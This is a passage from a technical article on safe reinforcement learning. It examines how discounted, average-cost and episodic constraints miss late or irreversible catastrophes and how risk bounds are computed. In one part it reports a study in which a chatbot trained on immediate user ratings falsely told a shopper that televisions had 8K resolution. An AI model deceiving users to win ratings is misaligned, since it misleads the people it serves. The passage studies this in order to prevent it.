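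Agnihotri and colleagues compared ACPO with five other algorithms, training each one five times. They trained the discounted baselines, including Constrained Policy Optimization, at γ = 0.999. In Gather with a simple point-shaped agent, ACPO earned 52.5% more average reward than Constrained Policy Optimization and 36.1% more than a close variant of it, without violating the constraint more. With a simulated four-legged robot, the gains were 41.1% and 61.5%, and ACPO met the limit. It violated the constraint more in Grid and Bottleneck, though it did better than the other algorithms.

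Part of ACPO's lead probably comes from the way it enforces the limit, rather than from averaging. Zhang and Ross's algorithm, ATRPO, also optimises an average, but with a constraint added it had one of the two lowest rewards in four of the tasks and broke the limit in all four. Agnihotri and colleagues had given ATRPO's constraint a fixed weight that they chose by hand, instead of a Lagrange multiplier that adjusts during training.

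All the costs in these tasks recur. An agent that touches a red ball can avoid the next one, and a traffic jam clears. Each evaluation run lasted 1,000 steps, which equals the effective horizon, 1/(1 − 0.999), of a discount factor of 0.999. Even in the discounted baselines, then, a cost at the last step kept 37% of its full weight. No run contained a delayed, irreversible event. Policy B, which is certain to burst the chemical plant's vessel at step 1,000, would have had a perfect record in such an evaluation, because steps are counted from 0 and the run would have ended at step 999.

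### Three ways to charge for a catastrophe

With a long-run average, the score of a catastrophe depends almost entirely on how many times the designer counts it. The table compares policy B with policy A, which has a 0.002 chance of exploding at step 10, and policy C, which has a hazard of 0.00001 at every step.

| Charge | A | B | C | What the average measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at the failure, once | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
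| 1 at every step in the failed state | 0.002 | 1 | 1 | Probability of ever failing |
| 1 at each failure, then repair and restart | 0 | about 0.001 | 0.00001 | Failures per step |

If the explosion incurs a cost of 1 only once, the total cost never exceeds 1, so the average cost over time approaches 0. Every policy therefore satisfies a limit d on the long-run average cost, even when d = 0. A limit of d = 0 on the discounted cost would at least rule out every policy that could ever cause an explosion.

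Assigning a cost of 1 to every step spent in the failed state avoids this. If the plant explodes during a run, the average cost of that run tends to 1, because the plant is destroyed for nearly all of it. Otherwise the average is 0. The expected average cost is therefore the probability of ever failing, which is also the expected undiscounted total of a one-time cost of 1. This measure ranks A as the safest, but it cannot distinguish B from C, or a hazard of one in 100,000 from one in a trillion. If either hazard lasts forever, the plant is certain to explode eventually, and the score is 1.

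Estimates of the average also take a long time to approach its true value. C is expected to spend 0.5% of the first 1,000 steps in the failed state and 37% of the first 100,000. A designer who estimates the average from short runs will judge C to be far safer than it is.

If the plant is repaired and restarted after each failure, the long-run average cost becomes a failure rate. B fails once every 1,001 steps, and C fails about once every 100,000. After at most a few restarts, A almost certainly reaches a run on which it never fails, so its rate is 0. This ranks all three policies sensibly, but only because the plant can start again. Slow repairs also lower the rate. If rebuilding B's plant takes a week, or 10,080 steps, the rate falls from 0.001 to 0.00009, because the plant is usually out of service and cannot explode. The designer can correct this by dividing by operating steps alone,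 or by assigning a cost of 1 to every step out of service, which gives B an average cost of 0.91.

Unlike discounting, which gives little weight to the far future, a long-run average gives no weight to any finite stretch of time. If a plant leaks at every step for ten years and never again, its average cost is 0. The average also doesn't depend on how harm is clustered. Leaking for one minute in every twenty has the same average cost as leaking continuously for one year in every twenty, if both patterns repeat forever.

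An example in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) shows that a limit on the average can even encourage clustering. A system has two modes. The constraint requires it to spend at least half its steps staying in the first mode, and it earns reward only for steps spent staying in the second. A step spent switching counts toward neither, so better policies switch less often. If the system leaves the first mode with probability ε at each step, and leaves the second just often enough to meet the constraint, its average reward is 1/2 − ε/(1 − ε). This is about 0.490 at ε = 0.01 and 0.499 at ε = 0.001. The reward approaches 0.5 as ε shrinks, but no fixed rule of this kind reaches it. If the rewarding mode is the harmful one, each improvement in reward lengthens the periods of uninterrupted harm, which average about 100 steps at ε = 0.01 and about 1,000 at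 ε = 0.001.

### Why permanent failure breaks the theory

Results about average cost usually assume that the system can recover from where it is. The assumptions come in several strengths, which Yu, Baek and Lee set out from the strictest to the most general:

- An ergodic model lets the system get from every state to every other under every policy, without a fixed rhythm.
- A unichain model has, under each policy that never chooses at random, a single set of states in which the system ends up and stays. It may pass through other states first.
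- In a weakly communicating model, some policy leads from any state to any other, apart from states that the system eventually leaves for good under every policy.
- A multichain model need not satisfy any of these conditions.

Lee and Ryu (2026) state in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* that in a unichain model, a policy's long-run average is the same from every starting state. In an ergodic model, which ACPO assumes, the influence of the starting state also fades exponentially fast, according to Aggarwal and colleagues.

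A plant that can explode irreversibly is never ergodic, because nothing leads back from the exploded state. If some policy can avoid the explosion forever, the plant may end up either running or destroyed, and no policy leads from destroyed back to running. The model is then multichain and not even weakly communicating. If every policy risks an explosion at every step, the plant can only end up destroyed, and the model is unichain. The theorems then apply, but they do not help in choosing a policy, because every policy has the same average cost. That average is 1 if the designer assigns a cost of 1 to every step spent in the exploded state, and 0 if the designer assigns it only once.

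Zhang and Ross write that most models of practical interest are ergodic or unichain. This is reasonable for the walking robots and queues they were concerned with, but a model with an avoidable, permanent disaster is neither ergodic nor unichain.

In the multichain case, the expected average may also not match the average of any actual run. Under Policy A, 998 runs in 1,000 have an average of 0 and the other two have an average of 1, which gives an expected average of 0.002. A limit on the expected average can place no effective limit on a run with a high average, as an example by Moshe Haviv illustrates.

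Proofs that a system learns well need similar assumptions for a more basic reason. If opening one of two unfamiliar valves would destroy a plant, no algorithm can learn which valve is safe by trial and error without risking the plant. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls a state a "trap" if entering it makes the learner lose reward in proportion to time from then on. It concludes that most methods with guarantees assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable.

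The assumption can take several forms. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) mentions regular resets, a communicating model, and judging the learner only by how well it does from its present state, regardless of how it got there. Under this last form, a controller that has destroyed the plant can still get a perfect score. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) states that no form of the assumption holds where a single action can be catastrophic.

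Resets make the problem easy to miss. A simulator that restarts after each crash makes an absorbing state recoverable, so the training model may satisfy the assumption even if the real plant does not.

### What the learning results of 2026 guarantee

Theorists measure learning under an average constraint with two running totals. Regret is the reward lost compared with the best policy that meets the limit. Violation is the total cost in excess of the limit. Steps below the limit count as negative, so a careful period can cancel a harmful one. If the violation after n steps grows no faster than √n, the average excess per step shrinks towards zero. Over a million steps, ignoring constant factors, a bound of n^(3/4) allows a total excess of about 32,000, a bound of n^(2/3) allows 10,000, and a bound of √n allows 1,000.

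Aggarwal and colleagues describe weakly communicating models as the largest class in which one can hope for guarantees that cover every case. Yu, Baek and Lee improved the bound for this class from n^(3/4) to n^(2/3) for an efficient algorithm in linear models, which describe large systems by a fixed list of features. They also proved strong duality, meaning that replacing the constraint with a suitably weighted penalty on cost gives the same optimal value. Earlier proofs relied on a linear program that is equivalent to the constrained problem only under stricter assumptions. Yu, Baek and Lee leave open whether strong duality holds in multichain models, which include the plant with an avoidable, permanent explosion.

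Yu, Bae and Lee developed the first efficient algorithm to limit the growth of both regret and constraint violation to √n in weakly communicating models with a modest number of states. Up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can achieve a better rate for both at once. Their method adds the accumulated violation, z, to the state. At each step, the algorithm receives the ordinary reward minus the increase in a penalty Φ(z), which is zero while z is at most 0, then grows quadratically and eventually linearly. Over a whole run, these increases add up to the final penalty. The rule for calculating reward never changes, whereas a Lagrange multiplier that changes during training makes earlier value estimates out of date. In a test of 32,000 steps, repeated ten times, the method's regret and violation both grew more slowly than the number of steps, while the violation of two earlier algorithms grew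 in proportion to it.

The guarantee requires the designer to know the reward and cost of every action, a margin by which some policy stays under the limit, and how much the bias of the best policy varies between states. A best fixed policy must also exist, and the example with two modes shows that it may not.

The constants are large as well. The bound on violation is proportional to the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 50,000 for a system with 100 states and 5 actions. Even if every other factor were 1, the bound would be useless for the first 2.5 billion steps, about 4,800 years for the plant, because until then it exceeds the largest possible violation. The algorithm did much better than the bound in the test, but that doesn't guarantee it will do so on another system.

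Yu, Bae and Lee also list a 2026 result by Satheesh and Aggarwal, which gives a rate of √n for very general policies in unichain models. That rate excludes approximation errors, which can grow in proportion to time. It is also based on the average cost of each successive policy rather than the costs the system incurs while learning.

None of these results was meant for catastrophes. If each explosion counts as 1, a violation of 1,000 over a million steps means 1,000 more explosions than the limit allows. The penalty Φ is also zero as long as the total stays within the limit, so after a long safe period the controller can cause a burst of harm without penalty.

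### Harms that suit an average

An average limit suits recurring harm that people can repair, such as small leaks, power use, delays and routine wear. The threshold d is then a tolerable rate. If each step lasts a minute and the designer accepts one minor leak a week, d is 1/10,080, or about 0.0001. The data have to cover many weeks' worth of steps. ACPO's experiments used batches of 2,500 steps, and at the permitted rate nearly four in five batches of that size would contain no leak.

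Before using an average, the designer should also ask whether a quiet year makes up for a bad one. It does for power use, but not for an explosion that kills people, even if the company can rebuild the plant within months. Years of safe operation afterwards would lower the average cost without making up for the deaths.

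## Limiting the undiscounted total over an episode or lifetime

The total cost counts every step's cost at full weight, so a late catastrophe counts as much as an early one. If a catastrophe incurs a one-time cost of 1, the expected total is the probability of catastrophe within the period counted, so the designer can set the threshold d to the largest acceptable probability. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, hold that in safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars, a designer may discount other rewards but not the probability of failure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, says that the cost may have its own horizon and discount factor.

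If a system can enter a hazardous region many times, the designer can count only the first entry toward the total. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this by adding a flag to the state that is 1 until the system first enters the region and 0 from then on. They multiply the cost by this flag, so a run that enters the region at least once has a total cost of 1.

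*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2024) sets the cost of each step to the probability that it leads to a forbidden state, instead of assigning a cost of 1 when an accident happens. Counting stops once the system reaches a forbidden state or its goal. The expected total is the same either way, because the chance of an accident at a given step is the chance of getting that far multiplied by the probability that the step leads to a forbidden state. Policy C, which has a hazard of 0.00001, would incur that cost at every step instead of a cost of 1 about once in 100,000 steps, so even a short run would reveal its risk. However, the designer has to know or estimate the probabilities.

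### Budgets for repeated harm

For harm that can recur, Markov's inequality links the expected count to the probability of any harm at all. If N is the number of violations in a run, then for any k above 0,

P(N ≥ k) ≤ E[N] / k.

With k = 1, this confirms that limiting the expected count to δ also keeps the probability of any violation at or below δ. The limit on the count is often much stricter than that goal requires. If every failure leads to 50 unsafe steps, limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to 0.001 allows a failure in only one run in 50,000, rather than one in 1,000.

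A budget of many violations gives no such guarantee. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) studied simulated robots in episodes of 1,000 steps with a budget of 25. With k = 1, the inequality shows only that the probability of a violation is at most 25, which is true of any probability. If an explosion counted as one violation, a policy that caused one explosion in every episode would use a twenty-fifth of the budget.

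The budget also does little to limit cost in the worst episodes. In an example from Tetteh and Fleming, 90 episodes in 100 have no cost and the other ten have a cost of 100 each. The mean is 10, well within the budget. Tetteh and Fleming therefore also measured the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, which is 100 in this example. On one navigation task, policies trained with Constrained Policy Optimization had a mean cost of 19 but averaged 139 in their worst tenth. Across three navigation tasks and five standard algorithms, the worst tenth averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget.

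Stricter constraints did not solve this on the navigation tasks with many hazards, where the reward collapsed before the worst tenth of episodes came within budget. But on two tasks in which a walking robot had to obey a speed limit, several methods brought the worst tenth within budget and kept the reward high. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this is possible when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding.

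Limiting the average cost over the worst tenth of episodes adds nothing for a catastrophe that can happen only once. If its probability p is below 0.1, that average is 10p, so the new limit is the old one rescaled. Giving the catastrophe its own cost signal and threshold, separate from those for bumps and speeding, is more useful, because a shared budget of 25 would let a policy offset an explosion by having fewer bumps.

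### Harm after the episode ends

An undiscounted total gives no weight to anything that happens after counting stops. In episodes of 1,000 steps, policy A has a total of 0.002, policy C has about 0.01, and policy B has 0 because its vessel bursts one step after the episode ends. Only B therefore meets a limit of 0.001, although it is the one policy certain to destroy the plant. With a discount factor of 0.99, B's explosion had a small but nonzero weight of 0.00004.

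Chow and colleagues assume that every run ends within some fixed number of steps, noting that most algorithms collect runs with a time-out. But the time-out belongs to the experiment, and the plant keeps running after it. The episode is the right period to count over only if the plant also stops or is reset when the episode ends. If a crew replaces the vessel after every 999 steps, B never bursts and its score of 0 is correct. A simulator supplies a new vessel at every reset, whether or not anyone will replace the one at the plant.

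Even when the environment really resets between episodes, the risk adds up. A limit of 0.001 per episode of 1,000 steps allows a probability of catastrophe of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.095, over 100 episodes. To keep the probability over all 100 below 0.001, the designer has to set the per-episode limit at about 0.00001.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024), a widely used software library for reinforcement learning, distinguishes two ways for an episode to end. Termination means the system has reached a state that ends the task, so the value of everything afterwards is 0. Truncation means time ran out, and the algorithm should use its estimate of what would have followed. In the paper's example, a racing car has to complete a number of laps. If the finish line terminates the episode, the car can cross it at a speed that would cause a crash moments later, because nothing after the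 line counts. If the finish line truncates the episode instead, the car learns to drive as though the race will continue.

The same choice affects a cost critic. If the code treats the time-out as termination, the critic learns that a dangerously thin wall has no future cost as long as it lasts until the time-out. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends using the value estimate of the last state when a run ends only because of the time limit. Newer software such as *rl-triton* (2026) also distinguishes time-outs from termination.

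This correction is necessary but may not be enough. The algorithm usually adjusts the Lagrange multiplier using the measured total, which still leaves out costs after the last step. The critic also needs data about what happens after that step. If every training run starts with a new vessel and stops at step 999, no run contains a burst, and the critic has to extrapolate to a vessel as worn as B's. Without discounting, a wrong estimate is even harder to correct, because a step with no cost passes it back unchanged.

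### When an episode is one answer or one task

Language model training usually treats one response or one task as an episode. Safe RLHF, a 2024 method that much of this work builds on, trains one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes the constraint as a limit on the expected harm score of a single response to a prompt. If a chatbot gives faulty wiring instructions and the user's house burns down a month later, the constraint can reflect this harm only if the scoring model detects the danger from the text.

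*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this limit on the average relaxes a stricter one, which requires every possible response to have a cost below 0. Because costs can be negative, harmless responses can offset harmful ones. With a threshold of 0, 99 responses with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of 99. Markov's inequality doesn't apply here because it requires nonnegative costs.

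A limit per response also has to account for how many responses the system will give. If each response has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, a chatbot that answers a million requests a day has a 63% chance of causing at least one on its first day. To keep the probability below 0.001 over a billion responses, the risk per response can be at most about 10⁻¹², which is far too small to measure by sampling responses.

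*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) uses smaller steps, each a single token (a word or part of a word), and discounts the cost. Harm late in a long response can therefore add little to the discounted total, and harm that occurs after the response still adds nothing.

Training episodes for agents that use software tools usually end when the task does. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains such agents on the outcome of a whole task, including whether they used tools safely and refused when they should have. Suppose an agent has to free some disk space and schedules a nightly script that deletes the oldest files. The task ends successfully that evening. Three weeks later, the script deletes the only copy of a company's customer records, but the training algorithm records no cost because the episode has already ended.

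Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a training method that compares several attempts at the same task and has no critic. It therefore can't correct for truncation by using a value estimate when time runs out. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a constrained version of GRPO for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, with a Lagrange multiplier that responds to the average safety cost in a batch of runs. Harm after the last step affects neither the comparison between runs nor the multiplier unless the designer includes it in the cost of the run.

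*Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026) criticises existing constrained methods for concentrating on short tasks, whereas a web-browsing agent's costs build up over long sequences of pages and requests. It therefore models requests, delays and failures together within a task. This counts the costs within the task more completely, but the agent can still leave something behind that causes harm after the task ends.

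### Counting the risk that remains

The most direct remedy is to count over the system's whole operating period. For the chemical plant, this means runs of 100,000 steps instead of 1,000. Simulating each run then takes 100 times as long, and the algorithm has to connect a burst with decisions made tens of thousands of steps earlier.

Alternatively, the designer can keep short episodes and add a final charge:

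lifetime risk = E[cost within the episode] + E[risk remaining at its end].

The remaining risk is the undiscounted probability that the catastrophe happens later in the system's life, given the episode's final state. It is 0 if the catastrophe has already happened. The table shows the result for a lifetime of 100,000 steps.

| Policy | Cost in steps 0 to 999 | Remaining risk if the plant is still intact | Lifetime risk |
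|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.002 | 0 | 0.002 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.010 | 0.628 | 0.632 |

For C, the plant is intact at the end of the episode with probability 0.990, so the final charge adds 0.990 × 0.628 = 0.622 to the 0.010 already incurred. All three policies now exceed a limit of 0.001, as they should.

The charge has to be based on information that the short episodes do not contain. For B, an engineer could measure how much the wall thins per minute and calculate when it will fail. The estimate must also reflect the risk under whichever controller will run the plant next, such as a cautious backup that takes over at step 1,000. An estimate that is too high keeps the limit safe but gives up some reward, while one that is too low can bring back the original fault. A discounted critic is unsuitable for making this estimate because it would assign almost no charge to a late burst.

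Mazumdar and colleagues end a run only at a goal or a forbidden state, never at a time-out, because a policy can satisfy a limit over a fixed horizon with certainty and still reach an unsafe state eventually. This works if nothing can go wrong after the goal, as for a robot that has put down its load and switched off. The end of a shift at the plant does not meet this condition, because the vessel is still as worn as before. They also assume that every run ends within a known number of steps under any policy, which is not true of a plant that can run indefinitely.

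*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tries something similar to the final charge with chatbots that advise people on what to buy, where to eat and which courses to take. In one example, a shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer had it. A model trained on ratings from the end of the conversation falsely claimed that two of them did. In the shopping experiment, satisfaction rose during this kind of training while the real benefit to users fell below zero, meaning they would have done better to buy nothing.

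Liang and colleagues then simulated the purchase and its outcome before asking for a rating. Training on these later ratings raised satisfaction and real benefit, and the chatbot admitted that no television met the requirement. A language model played the user and the judge during training, and a study with human participants also favoured the method. The simulated outcome depends on the television's actual features, so misdescribing them doesn't improve the chatbot's rating. A designer estimating a plant's remaining risk should likewise use some evidence that the controller cannot influence.

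These experiments concern disappointing purchases that become apparent soon after the conversation. To penalize an agent for a script that deletes records three weeks later, the simulation would have to cover those three weeks, including the disk filling up. Otherwise, the judge would see a tidy disk and give a good rating.

### A lifetime without end

Some designers may want a limit that holds forever, so that no horizon is needed. Let hₜ be the hazard at step t. The plant survives only if it survives every step, so

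P(catastrophe ever) = 1 − (1 − h₀)(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…

If the hazard is the same positive number at every step, the probability of surviving every step shrinks to 0, so the catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. No policy can then keep the probability of catastrophe under a limit below 1, and a Lagrangian algorithm that measured the risk correctly would keep increasing its multiplier without ever satisfying the constraint.

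What matters is the sum of the hazards, S = h₀ + h₁ + h₂ + …, because

1 − e^(−S) ≤ P(catastrophe ever) ≤ S.

A limit of δ = 0.001 is met whenever S is at most 0.001 and violated whenever S is above 0.0010005. The hazards therefore have to shrink quickly enough to keep their sum this small. The table gives the largest starting hazard that keeps S at 0.001.

| Hazard at step t | Sum over all steps | Largest starting hazard h₀ |
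|---|---|---|
| h₀ at every step | Infinite | None above 0 |
| h₀/(t + 1) | Infinite | None above 0 |
| h₀/(t + 1)² | 1.64 h₀ | 0.0006 |
| h₀, halving every 1,000 steps | 1,443 h₀ | 0.0000007 |

The second row is deceptive because the risk keeps accumulating even as the hazard falls towards zero and the plant seems to get steadily safer. Starting from a hazard of 0.0001, the sum passes 0.001 after about 12,400 steps, or less than nine days.

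In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) require the total extra risk of catastrophe to approach zero, whereas the usual guarantees only make the average loss per step approach zero. Their learner can ask a mentor what to do and may assume that an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. They prove that in the worst case, a learner that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is simple enough to learn, both the extra risk and the rate of asking approach zero as the planned number of steps grows.

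*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* adds that the total shrinks with the planned length of the run, not with each step taken. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the learner's, so it can't exceed the mentor's chance. A mentor with a hazard of 0.00001 per step has only a 0.00005 chance of surviving a million steps, so even a learner that blew up the plant immediately would have regret no larger than that. The result is therefore informative only for periods that the mentor is likely to survive.

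Most real plants have some hazard that no controller can remove, and wear tends to raise it. If the limit holds forever, only policies that eventually shut the plant down can satisfy it. At C's hazard of 0.00001 per step, a limit of 0.001 allows about 100 steps of operation in total. At a hazard of 10⁻⁸, it allows about 100,000. The limit therefore sets the plant's lifetime indirectly, and it is clearer to choose the lifetime explicitly. For a lifetime of 100,000 steps and δ = 0.001, the permitted constant hazard is about 10⁻⁸ per step, or a mean time to failure of about 190 years. An engineer can compare that figure with the known failure rates of vessels and valves before training starts.

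### Computing the probability from a known model

When the states are finite in number and the transition probabilities are known, a computer can calculate the undiscounted probability without simulating long runs. Consider a plant with three states: running, exploded and safely retired. In each step, a running plant explodes with probability 0.01, retires with probability 0.03 and otherwise keeps running. Let V be the probability that a running plant ever explodes. It has to satisfy

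V = 0.01 × 1 + 0.03 × 0 + 0.96 × V,

so V = 0.01/0.04 = 0.25. Most models have too many states to solve by hand in this way, and the usual method is value iteration. It starts with V = 0 for every state that has not failed, puts the current estimates into the right-hand side and repeats. Here the estimates are 0.01, then 0.0196, then 0.0288, and so on towards 0.25.

After k updates, the estimate equals the probability of an explosion within k steps, so it approaches the true probability from below. Stopping the updates early has the same effect as ending the episode early. Software commonly stops when an update changes the estimate by less than some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.001, this happens at the 58th update, when the estimate is 0.2266. The true probability is 0.25, so the error is 0.0234, more than 23 times the tolerance. A designer with a limit of 0.23 would wrongly accept the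 plant.

Small hazards make the error much worse. If the plant explodes with probability one in ten million per step and retires with probability three in ten million, its lifetime risk is still 0.25. But the first update changes the estimate by only one in ten million. With a tolerance of one in a million, the computation stops after that update and returns a lifetime risk of one in ten million.

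*Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) reports the problem in PRISM and Storm, two leading programs for checking such models. With a tolerance of one in a million, both returned 0.7248 for a probability whose true value was 0.75. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) notes that the tolerance in general has no formal relation to the final error, although the results are accurate enough in most cases studied. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), popular programs had no sound stopping rule until about a decade earlier.

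A safety limit needs an upper bound on the risk, and three methods supply one. Interval iteration runs the same updates a second time, starting from 1 instead of 0, so that the true value always lies between the two estimates:

| Updates | Estimate from below | Estimate from above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.9700 |
| 10 | 0.0838 | 0.7486 |
| 58 | 0.2266 | 0.3203 |
| 153 | 0.2495 | 0.2515 |

At the 58th update, the designer can already see from the upper estimate that the risk may be as high as 0.32. But interval iteration is slow. In Quatmann and Katoen's example, it needed about 300,000 updates to give a correct answer.

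Sound value iteration, their own method, also keeps track of the probability that the outcome is still undecided. After one step, the plant has exploded with probability 0.01 and is still running with probability 0.96, so the outcome is decided in 4% of runs and a quarter of those are explosions. The undecided runs start again from the same state, so a quarter of them will end in explosions too. The bound is

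0.01 + 0.96 × 0.01/(1 − 0.96) = 0.25,

which is exact after a single update. With several undecided states, the share of explosions among decided runs differs from one starting state to another. The method then uses the largest share for the upper bound and the smallest for the lower one, and the two bounds close in on the true value as the updates continue. On many practical models it was about 20% faster than interval iteration.

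Optimistic value iteration, by Hartmanns and Kaminski, guesses an upper bound slightly above the current estimate and tests it with one more update. At the 58th update, a guess of 0.2276 rises to 0.01 + 0.96 × 0.2276 = 0.2285, so the algorithm rejects it and continues from below. A guess of 0.26 becomes 0.2596, and because it has not risen, 0.26 is a valid upper bound. A higher input to the update never gives a lower output, so updating any number under 0.26 gives at most 0.2596. The estimates from below start at 0, so they can never pass 0.26, and neither can the true value that they approach.

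The equation can have more than one solution when the controller has a choice. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the lowest risk that any policy can achieve from each state, which they call β:

β(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and otherwise β(s) = min over actions of E[β(next state)].

Suppose the running plant can also idle for a step at no risk. The equation becomes β = min(β, 0.01 + 0.96β), and every number from 0 to 0.25 satisfies it. The correct answer is the smallest solution, 0, because a plant that idles forever never explodes. Updates that start from 1 converge to 0.25 instead, although updates that start from 0 stay there. Interval iteration avoids this problem by first searching the model for states from which some policy can avoid failure forever, and setting their value to 0.

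β at the start also determines whether a limit is feasible. If β exceeds the limit, no policy can meet the constraint, and training would be wasted. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a shield, which filters the actions available to the learner. The shield needs a proven upper bound on β because an underestimate could let through an action that is too dangerous.

Programming errors and rounding can still make a sound method give wrong results. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, report that a published version of sound value iteration contained an omission that affected only one of 78 test models. They wrote a version of interval iteration and used a proof program to check its correctness, including the rounding of each number. It was about as fast as existing tools. The guarantee applies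 only to the model of the plant, which may be inaccurate. If the real probability of an explosion per step is 0.02 instead of 0.01, the lifetime risk in the three-state example is 0.4, but any bound calculated from the model will still be based on 0.01.

An algorithm that chooses one action at a time can also fail when its probabilities are correct. Lee and colleagues give the example of a robot between a hazard and a goal, with a risk limit of 0.85. Always moving left gives shorter runs but a risk of 0.886, while always moving right has a risk of 0.588. When the current policy is to move right, the algorithm calculates that moving left once and then right thereafter has a risk of 0.824. This is within the limit, so it switches to moving left. It then calculates a risk of 0.886 and switches back, repeating the cycle forever. The cycle occurs because 0.824 is the risk of moving left once,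 but the policy the algorithm adopts moves left every time.

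## Keeping the permitted risk from growing during operation

Designers usually check a safety limit once, for the whole run as seen from the starting state. This check doesn't separately limit the risk the controller may take from states it reaches later, so the permitted risk in those states can rise far above the original limit.

### How a discounted allowance grows

Suppose a run is certain to reach a particular state at step t. The discounted cost then consists of what the policy has already spent by step t and the cost V from step t onwards, which γᵗ scales down:

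spent + γᵗ · V ≤ d, so V ≤ (d − spent) / γᵗ.

Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, derive this allowance for systems that observe their state imperfectly. If the policy has taken no risk so far, the allowance at step t is d/γᵗ. With d = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it is 0.027 at step 100 and 0.20 at step 300, and it reaches 1 by step 459. If each step is one minute, a chemical plant that has run without risk for five hours may take a 20% chance of exploding in the next minute and still meet the limit of 0.01 set at the start. After seven hours and 39 minutes without risk, it could be certain to explode and still meet that limit.

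To use the growing allowance, a policy must act differently in the same state late in a run than it did early on. It can do this if it takes the time step as an input, keeps track of its remaining budget, or replans with that budget. A memoryless policy can do so only if the state includes something that indicates how much time has passed, such as the thickness of a wall that wears down.

When reward and cost share a discount factor, a memoryless policy can be optimal, so tracking time doesn't increase the achievable reward. But training doesn't discourage policies that delay risk. Suppose again that running hot yields one extra unit a minute at a hazard of 0.0001, that running cool is safe, and that d = 0.005. One policy runs hot for the first 69 minutes and cool from then on. Another runs cool for 69 minutes and hot forever after. If we ignore the production lost after an explosion, both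 gain about 50 discounted units and have a discounted cost just under 0.005. But the first has a 0.7% chance of ever destroying the plant, while the second is certain to destroy it eventually.

### Why removing the discount is not enough

With γ = 1, the allowance no longer grows along a path that is certain to occur, but it can still be much too large on an unlikely one. If the policy reaches a state with probability p and takes no risk elsewhere, the constraint is p · V ≤ d, so the risk V from that state can be as high as d/p.

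Suppose the plant's lifetime risk is limited to 0.001, and a sensor fault occurs in one lifetime in 2,000. After the fault, the controller may keep producing until the plant explodes, even if it could shut down safely, because this adds only 0.0005 to the total risk. The total stays within the limit if the estimated fault rate is right. But if faults actually occur in 5% of lifetimes, the risk is at least 5%, whereas a controller that shut down after every fault would be safe at any fault rate.

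The operations researcher Moshe Haviv published a well-known example of a related problem in 1996. It uses a long-run average, with a limit of 0.125 on the expected share of time spent in bad states. From the start, half of all runs enter a part of the system that they never leave, where they earn nothing and spend 20% of their time in bad states. The other half reach a state y with two actions. Action a earns $10 a step, and action b earns $20 a step but leads to bad states 10% of the time. Choosing b gives an overall share of

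0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15,

which exceeds the limit, so the policy has to choose a. Yet someone who started at y would choose b, since 0.1 is below 0.125. What rules out b is the harm in the other half of the runs, which can no longer occur once the system is at y.

This seems to violate Bellman's principle, the rule that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from any state the plan reaches. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, show that a form of the principle still holds if the limit changes along the way. In Haviv's example, the other half of the runs uses up so much of the limit that only 0.05 is left at y, and a is the best action under that remaining limit.

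Haviv puts the blame on the constraint instead, and Chong and colleagues grant that the objection is legitimate. Their own example, "squander or save", shows that the changed limit can also become absurdly loose. A person wins the lottery with a small probability ε and wants to limit the expected share of time spent broke to 0.3. Losers who do not buy a yacht are broke 20% of the time. The limit L that remains for winners follows from

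ε · L + (1 − ε) · 0.2 = 0.3, so L = 0.2 + 0.1/ε.

They write that for ε below 1/11, the best plan is for a winner to squander the money. But by their own formula, L already reaches 1 at ε = 1/8, so at or below that value a winner can be broke all the time without exceeding the limit, assuming a plan without randomisation. Squandering is permitted after a win only because winning was so unlikely.

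Haviv's remedy is to require every run to stay within the limit. This works in the lottery example because a winner who squanders the money breaks the limit on that run. But it leaves no feasible policy in Haviv's own example, since half of all runs spend 20% of their time in bad states whatever the controller does. Chong and colleagues therefore propose limiting only the consequences that a decision can influence. The limit would then apply after actions a and b but not to the other half of the runs, and b would be the best action both from the start and from y.

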